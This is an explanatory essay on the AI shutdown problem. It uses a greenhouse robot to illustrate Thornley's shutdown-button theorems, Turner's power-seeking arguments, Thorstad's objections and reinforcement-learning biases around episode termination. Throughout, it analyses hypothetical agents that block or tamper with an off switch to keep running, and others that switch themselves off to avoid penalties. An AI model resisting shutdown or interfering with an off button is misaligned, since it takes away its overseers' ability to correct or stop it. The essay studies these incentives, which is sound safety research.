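# When an AI agent's objective makes shutdown ruin, and when only a setback

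## What would it mean for an agent to treat shutdown as ruin?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Warehouse robots and programs that write and run code for a user are both agents. Shutdown means any event after which the agent takes no more actions, whether someone presses a switch or a motor burns out for good. AI safety researchers study shutdown because switching off a misbehaving system is the obvious last resort, and it fails if the system resists. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the design task as building agents that shut down on request when they should, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

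Whether an agent has any reason to resist shutdown depends on its objective and on how being off scores under that objective. Shutdown can score badly without being the worst possible outcome, and even if it is the worst, the agent would not necessarily give up everything else to avoid it.

### Objectives, utilities and rewards

An agent's objective is whatever it tries to maximise or protect. Decision theorists, who study how choices should fit with beliefs and preferences, usually write an objective as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total.

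Knowing that an agent ranks shutdown last does not settle what it will do about it, because the distances between its scores for outcomes matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella scores 5 in any weather, and walking dry with free hands scores 10. The walker takes the umbrella, because taking it has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with an expected score of 4.4 against 4.

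An agent's utility function can depend only on the state of a greenhouse and not on the agent at all, so it need not be selfish. The function also need not exist inside the machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines utility over whole histories of the world and treats it as external to the agent, part of the problem that the designer sets. The statement that an agent "prefers" something can therefore be read as a description of its choices, with no claim about feelings.

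Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, writes objectives in another form. At each time step the agent receives a number, the reward. The sum of its rewards over time is the return, and the agent learns to make the expected return as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once more for every step of delay:

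G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

### The robot in the greenhouse

A robot has potted 40 of the 100 plants in a greenhouse when someone reaches for its off switch. If the switch works, the robot stops for good and a colleague pots 50 more plants, for a total of 90. If the robot blocks the switch, it spoils 5 plants in the process and pots the other 55, for a total of 95. Which objectives would make the robot block the switch?

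Take an objective that counts every potted plant in the greenhouse, whoever potted it. Being off scores 90 and blocking scores 95, so the robot blocks, by a margin of 5. Now take an objective that counts only the plants the robot itself pots from this moment on. Being off scores 0, because the colleague's work does not count, and blocking scores 55. (With discounting the gap narrows but stays wide: at one plant per step and γ = 0.99, those 55 plants have a return of about 42.)

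Both robots block, so an observer who saw only that would learn very little about either. If blocking spoiled 11 plants instead of 5, the greenhouse would end with 89, and the robot that counts every plant would let the switch work. The robot that counts only its own future plants would still block, because it would get 49 by blocking and nothing by stopping.

### Four attitudes to shutdown

An agent treats shutdown as *ruin* when it ranks no outcome below being off and its decision rule puts avoiding shutdown first, so that ordinary gains do not make up for a higher chance of it. Shutdown can also be *worst but tradeable*, meaning that the agent ranks nothing below it but will accept some risk of it for a large enough benefit.

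Most of the literature on AI and self-preservation treats shutdown as *instrumentally bad* rather than as ruin. Shutdown is then bad only because it prevents something else that the objective scores. Thorstad sets out the usual argument, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others, that staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue it. Thorstad objects that the argument needs further assumptions, since an agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can count against staying on.

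This third attitude concerns why shutdown is bad, while the first two concern how bad it is and what the agent will risk, so one agent can fit two descriptions. The robot that counts its own future plants gives being off a 0, the lowest score on its scale, only because no plants follow. For that robot, shutdown is both instrumentally bad and a worst outcome.

A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates, shows that an agent's resistance to shutdown reveals little about how much it stands to lose. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, including that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such, it reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it reliably presses the button itself. A slight preference either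 way is enough, so an agent that prevents shutdown may regard being off as a catastrophe or as a minor inconvenience.

It also yields agents that seek shutdown, whose attitude is the remaining one, *neutral or welcome*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent whose values are a row of eight numbers, with 3 for shutdown and at most 2 for anything else. That agent heads for shutdown, but if the 3 is swapped with one of the lower numbers, it may head for a room instead. Some theorists have drawn conclusions about power-seeking from the fact that most such swaps produce agents that avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replies that an agent is not motivated by values it might have had. A person who would hate to rob an old lady could perhaps have enjoyed it with other parents and another upbringing, but that doesn't make them any more inclined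 to do it. The reply seems right about an agent whose values are already fixed, but it does not settle which values a training process is likely to produce.

An agent can also be neutral in a less obvious way, by having no preference between a longer and a shorter run while still caring how well it does within a run of any given length. Thorstad discusses attempts to train such agents and objects that they give up useful work whenever a longer run would have allowed more of it.

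### Why a bottom rank is not enough

Continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, rules out ruin in the strict sense. It requires that for any bad outcome, any present situation and any improvement on that situation, some gamble between the bad outcome and the improvement is exactly as good as the present situation. The same gamble with a smaller chance of the bad outcome is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) acknowledges that many people object to this, saying they would not accept any chance of death in return for ten dollars. But it points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite the small chance of being killed.

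Suppose the robot that counts only its own future plants has blocked the switch and expects to pot 55 plants. It could rescue one of the spoiled plants, making 56, by a manoeuvre that has a probability p of burning out its motor before it pots anything. Being off scores 0, the lowest possible score. The gamble's expected score is (1 − p) × 56, which is more than 55 whenever p is below 1/56, or about 1.8 per cent. A robot that maximises expected utility would therefore accept a one per cent risk of the worst outcome on its scale to pot one more plant.

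So for shutdown to be ruin, the agent must also have a decision rule that rules out this trade. One such rule is maximin, under which the agent chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, connects the rule with the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would adopt it if they had to choose social arrangements without knowing their own place in them. Under maximin, the robot leaves the spoiled plant where it is however small p is, because the worst result of the manoeuvre is 0 plants and the worst result of leaving it is 55. Under the economist A. D. Roy's safety-first rule, the agent chooses the option with the lowest probability of ending at or below a disaster level d. If d is 0 plants, the robot again leaves the spoiled plant where it is.

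These refusals can greatly reduce the number of plants the robot pots. Suppose it can either pot one plant for certain or pot 55 with a one-in-a-million chance of burning out first. Both rules choose the single plant, even though the second option has an expected utility of just under 55.

Shutdown is ruin only if the agent ranks being off last and, under its decision rule, no gain elsewhere can make up for a risk of being off. Maximin alone is therefore not enough. For the robot that counts every potted plant, the worst case might be a fire that leaves none. Being off leaves 90 plants, which is far better, so if switching the robot off removed the risk of fire, maximin would recommend switching it off.

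Changing the kind of number assigned to shutdown can produce the same refusal while keeping the form of a utility function. Ordinary utilities are real numbers, so they are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) notes that continuity fails once an outcome has infinite disvalue. But any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so the agent would treat a one-in-a-billion risk of shutdown and a near certainty as equally bad. A lexicographic utility avoids this problem by comparing outcomes on one scale first and using a second scale only to break ties. The robot would compare its chances of staying on and consider plants only where those chances were equal.

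Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), discuss an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that bears on whether any agent can reasonably refuse such trades. A person's possible incomes run from over a million dollars a year down to nothing in steps of one dollar. A small risk of losing one dollar seems worth taking for a good enough chance of gaining one. But to Temkin, a risk of losing everything for one extra dollar seems never worth taking if you are well off. These judgements conflict if the agent will trade at every one-dollar step and its preferences over gambles are consistent in the ways that expected utility theory normally assumes, because the small trades then combine to make some risk of losing everything acceptable for one extra dollar. Someone who wants to keep the second judgement has to find a step where trading stops.

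An income has no obvious place for such a step. Shutdown might, because an agent is either running or off. But if an objective scores being off as zero plants, on the same scale as every other result, then being off is only one plant worse than a result of one plant. To make shutdown ruin, a designer or a training process has to treat being off as a separate kind of result, or set the threshold for disaster just above the score for being off.

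### Why the number for being off means nothing alone

The zero point of a utility scale is a matter of convention, as it is for temperature. Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility. The robot that counts all plants compares 90 with 95. If we subtract 10 from both, it compares 80 with 85 and still blocks shutdown.

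If we subtract 10 only from the outcome in which the robot keeps running, that outcome scores 85, while being off still scores 90. The robot now lets the switch work, although nothing in the greenhouse has changed.

In reinforcement learning, it is easy to overlook the condition that the shift must apply to every outcome. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relies on the fact that rescaling and shifting the reward function in this way doesn't change the best course of action, and its formula adds the constant to the reward of every state. This includes being off, if that is one of the states. But if the reward for being off is fixed at zero, as is usual after an episode ends, shifting the other rewards can turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it.

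A score of 0 for being off is therefore not neutral, and a large negative score does not necessarily make a robot avoid shutdown. A robot that scores being off at −100 will prefer to be shut down if everything it could do while running scores −200.

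## How bad is shutdown for an agent that scores the state of the world?

Since a score for being off means nothing alone, the natural measure for an agent that scores the state of the world is a difference. Let U be a utility function over the ways the world could turn out, whoever or whatever brings them about. The cost of shutdown, C, is the expected utility of the world if the agent stays on, minus the expected utility if it goes off:

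C = E[U | on] − E[U | off]

The choice of zero point cancels out of C. Both expectations use the agent's own probabilities, so C is the agent's estimate of the loss. People who know more about the situation may estimate it differently.

If nobody touches the switch, the greenhouse robot pots all 60 of the remaining plants and the greenhouse ends with 100. If someone switches the robot off, the greenhouse ends with 90. Shutdown therefore loses 10 plants, so the robot will sacrifice at most 10 to stay on. This is why it blocked the switch when doing so lost 5 plants, but not when it would have lost 11.

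A more capable colleague reduces C. If the colleague can pot all 60 remaining plants, the greenhouse ends with 100 either way, so C is zero and the robot has no reason to spoil any plants to keep running. C can also be negative. Suppose the robot is leaking oil, so that only 20 plants will survive if it keeps working, but 90 will survive if it stops at once. Then C is 20 − 90, or −70, and the robot switches itself off if it knows about the leak. Otherwise, it still calculates C as 10 and blocks the switch.

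These calculations don't assign a score to being off itself. Suppose a fire has started and only the robot can reach the hose. Shutting it down now would leave no plants, the lowest score on the scale, so C would be 100. In a greenhouse with sprinklers, C would still be 10, even though the robot would be off in both cases.

The robot will also risk shutdown for small gains. The manoeuvre that rescues one spoiled plant may burn out the motor. The robot expects 95 plants if it does nothing, 96 if the manoeuvre works, and 90 if the motor burns out and the colleague takes over. It therefore accepts any risk of burnout below one in six, whereas the robot that counts only its own future plants accepts only risks below about 1.8 per cent.

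### Why so many goals favour staying on

The general worry about shutdown rests on the claim that staying in operation helps with most goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, traces this idea to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's robot doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because its objective scores coffee and none arrives if the robot is shut down on the way to the machine.

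Different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one trying to satisfy its curiosity.

In the formula, the claim is that C is positive for a wide range of utility functions. But on this argument, shutdown is only instrumentally bad. If a second robot is standing by the coffee machine, switching off the first barely changes the chance that the coffee arrives. Once the cup is on the desk, shutdown is bad only to the extent that the robot thinks it may have brought the wrong cup.

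The argument also leaves the size of C largely open, because C depends on how much difference the agent makes and how highly its objective scores that difference. The coffee robot would resist shutdown less if an excellent replacement were ready to take over, whereas an agent for which shutdown was ruin would resist just as hard.

### From a preference to the button

An agent might prefer to stay on and still do nothing about it. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button gives conditions under which it will act. In what the paper calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent has three possible actions. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses the button with probability g. If it tries to prevent the press, the probability falls to f. If it tries to cause the press, the probability rises to h. These are again the agent's own probabilities. A press shuts the agent down at once, and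 without one it keeps running.

Suppose the greenhouse robot's chance of being switched off is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone (g), 0.1 if it prevents the press (f) and 0.9 if it causes the press (h). If there will be 100 plants when the robot stays on and 90 when it goes off, its expected score is 95 if it leaves the button alone, 99 if it prevents the press and 91 if it causes it. In general, prevention raises the expected score by (g − f) × C, where C is the score lost through shutdown, so the robot's choice depends on the sign of C, not its size.

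Thornley's First Theorem reaches the same result for a wider class of agents than those that maximise expected utility. In the theorem an agent chooses between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible futures with a probability for each. It has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses those predictions to work out which lottery each action amounts to.
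- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not mind whether it tampered with the button, if everything else about the two histories is the same.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one part to the other makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
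- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble with a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

In outline, the proof uses Backward Induction to treat each action as a gamble between a future in which someone has pressed the button and one in which nobody has. The two indifference conditions ensure that each future is as good after one action as after another, so the actions differ only in how likely they make each future. Better Chances then favours the action that makes the preferred future most likely.

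The third condition allows the agent to care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button, but not about the tampering itself. For example, in two histories nobody presses the button and 100 plants end up in pots, but in one of them the robot jammed the button first. An objective that counts only plants gives both histories 100, so it meets the condition.

This is also the condition a designer would most naturally try to break, since the others are hard to give up. An agent without Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. In the example above, tampering gains the robot only 4 plants, so a robot that deducted 5 from its score for tampering would leave the button alone. But Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that they had trained this aversion strongly enough,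 or generally enough to cover every way of interfering with a button.

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents are rarely indifferent between the two futures. If they usually were, the earlier theorem would matter little. The Second Theorem adds a condition called Completeness, under which the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them. If the agent is exactly indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y, so a slight improvement to either X or Y ends the indifference.

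Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. In a short run it can discover anything from 0 to 5 facts, and in a long run also from 0 to 5, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. That makes 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the greenhouse, C is zero only if the colleague would pot exactly 60 plants. (Agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs violate Completeness.)

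In the First Theorem's setting, trying to prevent the press changes only the probability of a press. Real interference usually takes time and energy, and a small C might not outweigh that. The Third Theorem addresses this by considering how patient the agent is. Suppose a robot would pot 3 fewer plants in the morning in order to pot 8 more in the afternoon. Suppose it also prefers an ordinary day's work to the same morning followed by shutdown at noon. By transitivity, it prefers the day with the worse morning and better afternoon to the ordinary morning followed by shutdown. It would therefore give up 3 plants in the morning if that kept it running in the afternoon. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

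### How many objectives favour staying on?

Thornley's First Theorem assumes a preference and derives an action from it. Turner and colleagues ask which preference an agent is likely to have, and answer by counting. They use the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Shutdown is an absorbing state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

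Suppose the agent can settle in shutdown or in any of k other states, and can stay in each indefinitely. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. If the discount factor is close to 1, the rewards collected on the way hardly matter, because the agent receives the final state's reward on every step from then on. It therefore settles in the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to be that one, so the agent picks shutdown with probability 1/(k + 1). This probability is 10 per cent with 9 other states and 1 per cent with 99.

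A short-sighted agent behaves differently. Suppose it can first step either to the off switch or into a corridor that leads to the other k states. If its discount factor is zero, it compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, and it picks the off switch half the time, however large k is.

Turner and colleagues do without the random draws by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. Whenever a reassignment makes shutdown the single best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle makes that state better than shutdown. So at least as many reassignments favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown.

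If we treat the "game over" screen in the video game Pac-Man as a state that never changes, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive in the long run, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

The model gives shutdown a reward drawn in the same way as every other state's, and an agent that is shut down receives that reward at every step for ever. By symmetry, if there are k other states, shutdown is the best state in only 1 out of k + 1 draws and the worst in the same proportion. With 9 other states, it is best in 10 per cent of draws, worst in 10 per cent, and in between in the other 80 per cent. A far-sighted agent therefore avoids shutdown in nine draws out of ten, but in eight of those nine some other state is worse.

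The average loss from shutdown is also limited. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown has an average reward of 1/2, while the best of the k other states has an average of k/(k + 1). The average loss per step is therefore 1/6 with two other states, 0.4 with 9, and 0.49 with 99. As the number of other states grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to avoid shutdown, but the average loss never reaches half the range of possible rewards.

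### What the counting leaves out

These numbers depend on drawing a separate random score for each state. A robot idling in the middle of a room is in one state, and a robot idling by the window is in another. If the model divides the room into 99 spots, a far-sighted agent picks shutdown in 1 per cent of draws. If the model treats the whole room as one spot, the agent picks shutdown in half of them. Most objectives would score all 99 spots alike, which leaves only two scores to compare, so the agent would again pick shutdown in half of draws.

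Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar objection with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting various numbers of sheep. The agent can move among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. It would then follow that designers could keep agents from causing harm just by telling them about Dreamland.

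The likely objection to this argument is that a sophisticated agent would see the states of Dreamland as much the same and score them alike, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. This seems right about the probabilities, but it does not show that agents would score shutdown as highly as the things they could do while running.

Turner and colleagues concede that some reassignments are much more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose a designer fixes the reward for being off at 0.9, and the other nine rewards are still drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All nine are below 0.9 about 39 per cent of the time, so a far-sighted agent picks shutdown almost four times as often as before. If the designer fixes the reward at 0.5, the agent picks shutdown about once in 500 draws.

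The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2025) questions how much anyone can conclude from random goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds that randomly selected desires make some choices more likely without guaranteeing them, and he disputes how strong these biases are and how much they depend on the way the desires are selected. He does find biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Shutdown closes off later choices, so Gallow's results weaken the argument for avoiding shutdown without removing it.

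*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the dispute by deriving whether shutdown is a loss or a gain from premises about the agent's persistence, without assuming a distribution over goals. It concedes that the size of the loss or gain is an open question. The result depends heavily on those premises, since in the greenhouse the answer changed when the colleague became more capable or the robot sprang a leak, even though the goal stayed the same.

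A more direct approach is to ask which goals training produces. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best performance in training. This assumption does not constrain the rewards in situations that never came up in training. If shutdown is one option in such a situation, and there are many states that the agent could keep returning to, most of the possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

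Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalise from their training. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen an albino snake. Similarly, it could learn to honour shutdown requests in situations it has not met before. This is a good objection, but it depends on training that includes something relevant to shutdown requests, and Thorstad accepts that one might worry about how little experience of them current training provides.

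### When an agent has several goals

Even if survival would help with most goals, most agents might not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that certain things, such as survival or money, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad has many goals that money would help with, but he would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

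Thorstad's objection that some of an agent's goals can count against staying on relies on this gap. An agent has reason to stay on only if survival helps with its goals taken together, which depends on how much weight each has. The greenhouse robot might count potted plants and also subtract points for overriding a person's request. If it subtracts 20, blocking the switch scores 95 − 20 = 75, less than the 90 for being off, so the robot lets the switch work. If it subtracts only 3, blocking scores 92, so the robot blocks the switch.

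A utility function already combines all of an agent's goals, so C is the agent's total loss from shutdown. That doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, which is about this total, because the coffee argument shows only that one component of it is usually positive.

The subtraction of 20 is enough in a greenhouse where staying on is worth 10 plants, but it makes no difference in a nursery where staying on is worth 1,000. Respect for requests protects the off switch at every scale only if its weight grows with the stakes or if the agent never trades it against other goals.

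High stakes can also favour shutdown. Thorstad is mainly concerned with cases in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent damage on a similar scale. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so we can expect the agent to resist shutdown only if we assume that it gives no weight to human welfare or that its other goals often outweigh the catastrophe.

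### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem begins with a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. The theorem describes the first preference, which an agent has before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

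C depends partly on what the agent believes. Suppose the greenhouse robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has an oil leak. Its estimate of C is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 − 90, or 9.2 plants. Then someone reaches for the switch. If people do this in 90 per cent of cases with a leak and 5 per cent of cases without one, the robot should raise its probability of a leak to about 15 per cent. C falls to about −2.3, and a robot that cares only about plants will let the switch work.

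The result depends on how informative the robot takes the request to be. If people reach for the switch in 10 per cent of cases without a leak, perhaps to go home early, the probability of a leak rises only to about 8 per cent. C is then about 3.3, and the robot blocks the switch if it loses little by doing so. Thorstad connects this way of learning from requests with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats what people do as evidence of what they want, and notes that the approach has critics.

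The other change is to the history itself, because jamming a button after someone has asked you to stop is different from jamming it when nobody has said anything. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering, so it would fail the theorem's third condition. Thornley's doubts about whether such an aversion would be strong or general enough apply here too. Thorstad is confident that the dog won't eat him even though it does not always obey. He answers that an agent, too, can fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop when they emphatically warn it of a catastrophe.

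A good reply on Thornley's side is that a robot that knows about its leak and cares about the plants switches itself off, whereas people need the button when the robot's own calculation has gone wrong, and in those cases the robot is likely to put C above zero. If the robot is mistaken about the facts, as in the leak example, the request may correct it. But the mistake may be in the objective. Suppose the designer wrote an objective that counts plants in pots, whether alive or dead. The leak then doesn't affect the robot's score, so C stays at 10 whatever the robot learns about the leak.

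Whether such a robot stops depends on whether it gives separate weight to the request, and we cannot tell that from the convergence argument. The reply also doesn't make shutdown any worse for the robot than losing 10 plants. Even this robot would let itself be switched off if blocking the switch would leave 11 pots empty, though the oil would still be spreading across the floor.

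## What does reinforcement learning score after an episode ends?

If someone switches off the robot that counts every plant in the greenhouse, its score still includes the 50 plants that the colleague goes on to pot. An agent scored by a sum of rewards, however, receives no more rewards once it is off. The time after shutdown still needs a value in the sum, and most reinforcement learning sets it to zero.

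### Where the zero comes from

Many tasks come in separate runs called episodes, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Other tasks, such as keeping a greenhouse at the right temperature, have no natural end. The return has a last term in chess but not in the greenhouse, so the two kinds of task seem to need different formulas.

The standard textbook approach is to treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives a reward of zero on every step. If a game gives rewards of 2, 5 and 1 before it ends, the endless sum 2 + 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + … is 8, the same as the sum of the three real rewards. The two sums also agree if we discount later rewards, so one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach as common practice.

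The zero is therefore a notational convenience, not a judgement about how bad it is to be off. Turner and colleagues also treated shutdown as an absorbing state in their counting argument, but they drew its reward at random, as they did for every other state. Here the reward for shutdown is fixed at zero, while the rewards for running can take any value.

Programmers often don't write this zero down as a reward at all. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the return that follows each action. After every step it moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. Researchers call this use of one estimate to update another *bootstrapping*. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, gives the target for a car whose episode ends when it crashes:

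y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(next state, next action)

Here c is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. A crash multiplies everything after it by zero, so only the reward r is left. Suppose the reward is 1 on every step, including the crash, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if the car drives on and 1 if it crashes. If the reward is −1 on every step instead, the target is −10 for driving on and −1 for crashing. The same line of code therefore makes crashing 9 worse than driving on with the first reward and 9 better with the second.

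### Adding a constant to every reward

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of +1 per step forever is worth 10, and a reward of −1 per step forever is worth −10. Ending the episode immediately is worth 0 in both cases.

To see the general pattern, suppose an episode lasts N steps and we add a constant c to each of its rewards. The return changes by

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

If c is 1, this adds 1 to the return of a one-step episode, about 4.1 to a five-step episode and about 6.5 to a ten-step one. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The same holds for tasks that end if we also add c to the reward for the absorbing state, because the agent then keeps receiving c after the episode is over.

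An agent that gets −1 for each step it runs and 0 for each step off therefore has the same preferences as one that gets 0 for each step it runs and +1 for each step off. Few designers would choose to reward a robot for being off, but many penalize each step, which can have the same effect.

The signs of the rewards also determine how shutdown ranks among possible outcomes. If no reward is negative, no return can fall below zero, so no outcome is worse than stopping at once, though this is still not ruin for an agent that maximises expected return. If no reward is positive, stopping at once is the best outcome. If rewards can have either sign, stopping at once can rank in between, and the agent prefers to stop only when it expects a negative return from continuing.

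A designer who wants the greenhouse finished quickly might give the robot −1 for every hour until the job is done. If the robot needs 6 hours to pot the remaining 60 plants and γ is 0.9, finishing has a return of about −4.7, while switching off immediately has a return of 0. The robot will therefore press the off switch itself if it can reach it, leaving the 60 plants unpotted.

A bonus for finishing can solve this, but longer jobs need a larger bonus. It has to be more than about 7.9 for a 6-hour job and more than about 65 for a 20-hour job, because the hourly penalties add up while discounting shrinks the bonus.

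Alternatively, the designer could keep giving the robot a reward of −1 an hour after a shutdown for as long as any plants remain. If no colleague steps in, being off then has a return of −10, the lowest possible. That makes shutdown the worst outcome instead of the best, although the robot's rewards while running haven't changed. If a colleague would finish the job in 8 hours, being off has a return of about −5.7, only about 1 worse than finishing without an interruption.

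Economists face the same problem when people in their models can choose how long to live. One common way to score a year in which someone consumes an amount x is −1/x, which rises with consumption but is always negative. The negative sign doesn't matter if everyone in the model lives equally long. But if people can buy extra years and death scores zero, each extra year lowers their total score, so they would refuse life-extending medicine even if it were free. Adding a constant to the score for each year alive avoids this, but the constant then largely determines what a year of life is worth. Economists have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how much people pay to reduce their risk of dying.

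### Imitators that loiter and imitators that quit

A penalty of −1 per step works well for training an agent to leave a maze if the exit is the only way to end the episode. If falling into a pit also ends the episode, the agent has a reason to head for the exit or the pit, whichever is nearer. A designer may spot this problem when writing the rewards by hand, but it is harder to spot when the agent learns its rewards from data.

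Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the problem in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert. Two formulas for the agent's reward were in common use: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. The algorithms implicitly gave the absorbing state a reward of zero, so the formulas were not interchangeable, even though both increase with D.

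Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect with a two-step task. The expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal, which ends the episode. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last, and close to zero for going back from the middle to the start. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and then finishes gets about 1.06, more than the expert, even though the reward was meant to make it copy the expert.

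Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent could learn from the zero without expert demonstrations. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and fixed the discriminator at 0.5 so that every action earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached an episode reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than that of an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. Since the reward it learned from was constant, the agent could collect more only by making the episode last longer.

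The same formula failed on two tasks where speed mattered. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and in the other, it had to push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the zero left in place, the agent completely failed to learn what the demonstrators were doing.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests designed to isolate this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave early. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. Of the three published implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning they tested, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−,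 while the third did the reverse.

So whether an agent prolonged its episode or ended it early depended on whose code the researcher used. An algorithm can score well on a benchmark task just because its bias happens to suit that task.

An algorithm that learned from preferences between pairs of clips showed another form of the problem. Its results on both tests ranged from random to expert level. The clips were all the same length, and every step in a given test had the same true reward, so the comparisons contained no information about whether that reward was positive or negative. The agent kept its initial, random reward function and did well when that function happened to suit the test. Comparisons between clips of equal length can never reveal a constant added to every reward, and an agent needs to know that constant in a task that can end early.

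### Learning a score for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this problem by having the agent learn the reward for the absorbing state. They add one number to the description of each state, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. The discriminator is then trained on endings from both the expert's and the agent's records, and it rewards endings according to how typical they are of the expert. Ending can therefore earn a high reward if the expert's episodes end because the job is done, but ending by a fall earns a low one if the expert never falls over. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

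The learned reward for the absorbing state has a large effect because the agent receives it on every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.3 per step is worth 29.7 when the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues tried computing this sum with a formula, but training was much less stable than when the agent estimated it step by step.

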